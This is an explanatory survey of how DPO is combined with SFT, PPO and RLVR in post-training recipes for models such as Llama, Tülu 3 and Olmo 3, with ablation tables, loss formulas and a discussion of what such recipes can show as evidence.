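OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, set the early pattern of SFT, followed by training a reward model and then PPO. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) credit models like InstructGPT with pioneering the standard recipe. OpenAI's choice of PPO is not evidence that it beats DPO, because DPO did not appear until a year later.

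The change of method is clearer in Meta's Llama models. According to the RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Llama 2 (July 2023) went through several rounds of rejection sampling and PPO, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. In rejection sampling, as in RAFT, the model learns to imitate its own highest-scoring responses. For Llama 3 (July 2024), Meta kept the repeated rounds and rejection sampling but replaced PPO with DPO. In each of six rounds, Meta trained a reward model, used it to select responses for SFT, and then ran DPO. The best models from each round generated responses for the next.

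Meta dropped online reinforcement learning for Llama 3 but kept a reward model to filter the data. Llama 3's success shows that a leading developer could do without PPO, but not that preference pairs and a DPO loss are enough on their own.

### Why Tülu 3 uses DPO

The Allen Institute for AI built the Tülu 3 chat models on the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1. It trained them with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). To choose a preference method, Lambert and colleagues trained an early SFT checkpoint on UltraFeedback with four algorithms, including PPO. They trained PPO's reward model on the same dataset.

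| Method | Runs | β | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | | | | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 2 and 10 | 1 | 51.8 and 52.9 |
| PPO | 2 | 0.0325 and 0.05 | 1 | 54.5 and 55.5 |
| DPO | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 2 to 15 | 3 | 46.8 to 56.1 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 1 | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

Only length-normalised DPO improved on the checkpoint. It divides each log-ratio by the length of the response, which should reduce the bias towards long answers:

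$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The scores reflect differences in settings more than differences between losses. Ordinary DPO was run only once, for three epochs. With the same learning rate and number of epochs, the length-normalised version scored between 46.8 and 55.7, so it was not clearly better. It got the top score when training was cut to one epoch, which added 3.9 points at β = 5, but ordinary DPO was not tested with one epoch.

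Ordinary DPO's β was probably too high as well. For two responses of 500 tokens each, a length-normalised β of 5 has the same effect as an ordinary β of 0.01. The ordinary run used 0.1, while Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best DPO results on Llama 3.1 8B with 0.003.

Later in development, Lambert and colleagues compared PPO with DPO more closely. They fitted a reward model to one of their DPO datasets, took PPO's prompts from the same data, and tried several KL coefficients and warm-up settings. PPO's average score came close to DPO's but stayed slightly below it. PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes (servers with several GPUs each), while DPO took 4 hours on one node, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time. They trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and say that more tuning or compute could well have raised PPO's score.

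They chose DPO because it seemed more economical and reward models are hard to evaluate. Inexperience with PPO can't explain the choice, because the team included Ivison, whose own comparison had put PPO 0.7 points ahead of DPO, and Huang, who had catalogued PPO's implementation details.

#### How the pairs were built and what each stage added

For most of the preference data, four models picked at random from a pool answered each prompt. GPT-4o rated their responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest mean rating was labeled chosen, and a random lower-rated response was labeled rejected. For some instruction-following pairs, GPT-4o instead relaxed one constraint in the prompt, and a response to the relaxed prompt was labeled rejected.

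The 8B model trained on about 271,000 pairs. In one subset of 19,444 pairs, the SFT model had written one of the two responses, and including such pairs raised the average score in a separate test. Adding new prompts also helped, but forming more pairs from the same prompts did not. Training on 383,000 pairs from 64,000 prompts worked about as well as training on 64,000 pairs. The choice of judge mattered little, with average scores between 56.6 and 57.3 for five judges.

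The table gives average scores after each stage. The 405B average covers ten tests instead of twelve, so only its changes are comparable with those of the smaller models.

| Model | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 60.1 | 64.4 | 64.8 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 72.6 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

DPO improved performance more than RLVR at every model size, and its largest effect was on chat. It raised the 8B model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.4% to 33.5%, though a GPT-4 model judges that test and GPT-4o had labelled the preference pairs used for training. The same model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 87.2. RLVR was aimed more narrowly at mathematics and precise instruction following. At 405B, DPO lowered the MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, and RLVR then raised it to 67.3.

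Lambert and colleagues also kept a set of tests that they did not look at during development. On these, DPO added 2.0 points at 8B and 3.4 at 70B, while RLVR added 0.5 at 8B and nothing at 70B. The gain from DPO therefore did not come only from choosing data and settings based on the development scores.

Lambert and colleagues also tried online DPO, using a learned reward model to label solutions to mathematics problems. GSM8K accuracy hardly changed and MATH accuracy fell, and they dropped the method without exploring it extensively. Lanchantin and colleagues later got clear gains in mathematics from online DPO, but they labelled solutions with an answer checker, which may be the important difference.

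### What DPO adds before reinforcement learning in Olmo

The same institute used the same order of stages for its next models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that RLVR raised the average score after DPO from 40.6 to 42.7 for the 1B model and from 55.9 to 56.5 for the 7B model. After a first pass of RLVR, the 13B model's mathematics scores were below those of an earlier development model, so the team trained it further, ending with MATH problems alone.

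*Olmo 3* (2025) uses DPO for a different purpose, to improve reasoning in its Think models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Most developers of open reasoning models had skipped preference training, which they saw as a way to improve style and values. The Olmo team turned to it because SFT on a stronger model's outputs had stopped helping. Continued SFT on solutions from Qwen3 32B lowered the average score of a 7B development checkpoint from 70.3 to 64.5.

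They then kept those solutions as the chosen responses and had a tiny model, Qwen3 0.6B, write the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the score to 72.9. This approach, delta learning, assumes that the difference between the two responses matters more than the quality of either. It needs no judge because the larger model is better almost everywhere, averaging 83.2 on the same tests compared with 35.1 for Qwen3 0.6B. The final dataset had 200,000 prompts.

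Olmo's results with these pairs seem to conflict with the experiments on fresh responses. The model in training wrote neither response, and Tang and colleagues found that a small policy learned little from fixed pairs written by a much better policy. Olmo may have done better because the two responses in each pair differed greatly in quality. It may also have helped that the SFT stage had already taught Olmo to imitate reasoning from QwQ-32B, another Qwen model, so Qwen3's solutions were probably fairly similar to Olmo's own.

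To find out whether DPO is still useful when reinforcement learning follows, the team trained the 7B model with each stage alone and with both:

| Training after SFT | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
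| DPO, then RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

With DPO first, the final average was 2.2 points higher. Evaluation noise is unlikely to explain the difference, because the average of all ten tests should have a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points between evaluations, based on the variation the team measured on each test. But each row is a single training run, and that estimate doesn't include differences between runs.

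Both reinforcement learning runs lasted 1,000 steps, so the ablation does not show whether a longer run without DPO would have caught up. It might have on some tests, since the 32B model was still improving after 2,300 steps. Even then, DPO would be attractive as a way to shorten training, because the original reinforcement learning run for the 7B Think model took about 15 days, and a faster version of the program later took 6.

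Long reinforcement learning can also undo some of what DPO taught. In the table, RLVR meant an algorithm based on GRPO, without a KL penalty or division by the standard deviation. Its rewards came from answer checkers, unit tests and, for chat, a language model that scored responses from 0 to 1. The same method produced these results at 32B:

| Olmo Think 32B | AIME 2025 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
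|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 66.2 | 83.9 | 69.1 |
| DPO | 70.7 | 80.6 | 78.6 |
| 750 steps of RL (Olmo 3) | 72.5 | 89.0 | 74.2 |
| 2,300 steps of RL (Olmo 3.1) | 78.1 | 93.8 | 69.1 |

By the end, the model was much better at mathematics and at following exact instructions, but its chat score had returned to its level before DPO. The Instruct models, which answer without long reasoning, followed a similar pattern. At 32B, DPO raised AlpacaEval 2 from 42.2 to 69.7 and reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8, while accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 12.7 to 35.2 after DPO and to 67.8 after reinforcement learning. For these models, the team added pairs judged by a GPT model and multi-turn conversations, and adjusted the data to discourage long answers.

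### DPO as a last step

Meta put preference training last in Llama 4 (2025). Its announcement, quoted by Lockwood in *llama 4*, gives the order as light SFT, online reinforcement learning and light DPO. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of public information, lists the same stages. This order could help if reinforcement learning reduces chat quality, but Meta gave a different reason, saying it had learned that SFT and DPO "can over-constrain the model".

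If a model's answers become too similar, reinforcement learning has fewer different attempts to learn from. In the Olmo results, the 7B model's output was less varied after DPO, but the model solved more AIME problems than the SFT model when both had up to 32 attempts per problem, and it remained the better starting point for reinforcement learning. Meta may have seen a real problem with its own data and much larger models, but it gave no measurements to support its remark.

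Several reports from 2026 also place DPO late in training, usually in its online form. *Ministral 3* (2026), on a family of small models from the French company Mistral, describes using online DPO after reinforcement learning to polish conversation and match users' preferences. A reward model scores the new responses with their reasoning removed, so the scores reflect only the answer that a user would read.

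*Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) gives more detail on the loss. A reward model compares two fresh responses and estimates the probability $p$ that one is better. Instead of treating that response as the certain winner, training weights both outcomes:

$$\mathcal{L}=-p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

where $m$ is the difference between the implicit rewards. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(m)=p$. If the reward model is only 55% sure, the policy aims for a margin of 0.2, and if it is 95% sure, for a margin of 2.9. Ordinary DPO sets no such target. The developers used this stage partly to stop the model from generating text endlessly, and it brought the rate of such failures down to 3.8%.

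*Apertus 1.5* (2026) also starts preference training after reinforcement learning. The 8B model starts with online DPO, while the 70B model first trains on a fixed dataset, a step its developers found improved it in all areas. Online DPO on the 8B model used 24 nodes, eight of them only for judging responses.

Other developers still run DPO before reinforcement learning. *Thomson* (2026) describes two such DPO stages, one on broad preferences and one on research tasks that the model carries out as an agent. Its developers call reinforcement learning the most direct way to get the behaviour they want, but an expensive one. They found it cheaper to use fixed pairs to teach things like the model's identity and output format.

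Some recipes use only one of the two routes. According to *llm post training* (2026), a set of teaching slides from Argonne National Laboratory, Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 with SFT and then APO (a relative of DPO), then merged several checkpoints to restore its ability to handle long texts. For Nvidia's Nemotron 3, the slides list SFT followed by reinforcement learning with GRPO, using both verifiable rewards and human feedback, and no contrastive stage.

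| Model | Order of training | Role of contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | SFT, PPO | None |
| Llama 2 (2023) | SFT, then rounds of rejection sampling and PPO | None |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Six rounds of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO | Replaces PPO |
| Tülu 3 (2024), OLMo 2 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | General quality before reinforcement learning |
| SmolLM3 | SFT, APO, merging | The only preference stage |
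| Olmo 3 (2025) | SFT, DPO, RLVR and judge rewards | Better reasoning before reinforcement learning |
| Llama 4 (2025) | SFT, online reinforcement learning, DPO | Light final stage |
| Nemotron 3 | SFT, RLVR and RLHF with GRPO | None |
| Ministral 3, reasoning models | Reinforcement learning, online DPO | Polishes conversation |
| Thomson (2026) | Two stages of DPO, reinforcement learning | Cheaper start |
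| Apertus 1.5 70B (2026) | Reinforcement learning, offline DPO, online DPO | General alignment |

Developers still use contrastive training, but often as one stage among several. They now do much of the training on mathematics and code with verifiable rewards. The boundary between the two approaches is less clear in chat, because a judge's scores can either serve directly as rewards for reinforcement learning, as in Olmo 3, or determine the preferred responses for online DPO, as in Apertus 1.5.

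### How far a recipe can serve as evidence

A released model proves that its recipe can work at that size. Tülu 3 showed that both length-normalised DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), using PPO, could run on a 405-billion-parameter model, although the team used a critic of only 8 billion parameters to save compute. Such reports are also a good source on compute use. For Tülu 3 8B, DPO took 80 GPU-hours and the final RLVR run took 520. At 70B, the figures were about 1,200 and 2,900, so DPO saved proportionally less.

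Recipes are much weaker evidence about which method is better, because the stages differ in more than their loss. Olmo 3's DPO stage introduced new solutions from a stronger model along with the contrastive loss. SFT on the same solutions failed, which rules out plain imitation as the source of the gain, and few reports include even that check. But none of the four runs in the ablation used a reward model fitted to the same pairs, so a reward-based method might have gained as much from them or more. It is just as uncertain which order of stages is better, because none of these developers compared DPO before reinforcement learning with DPO after it on the same model.

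Developers also seldom publish what failed. If ten teams try a method and only the two that succeed report it, the method will look more reliable than it is. Lambert and colleagues are unusual in describing their unsuccessful online DPO runs. The recipes are not independent evidence for DPO either, because Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 all come from one institute, which reused its data, code and experience.

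Developers of closed models disclose the least about their post-training. Lambert and colleagues noted that on 20 November 2024, none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena had publicly available post-training data, and that most successful models came with little information about their recipes. Public reports are therefore most informative about open models whose developers had limited compute, and these developers had the strongest reason to prefer DPO.
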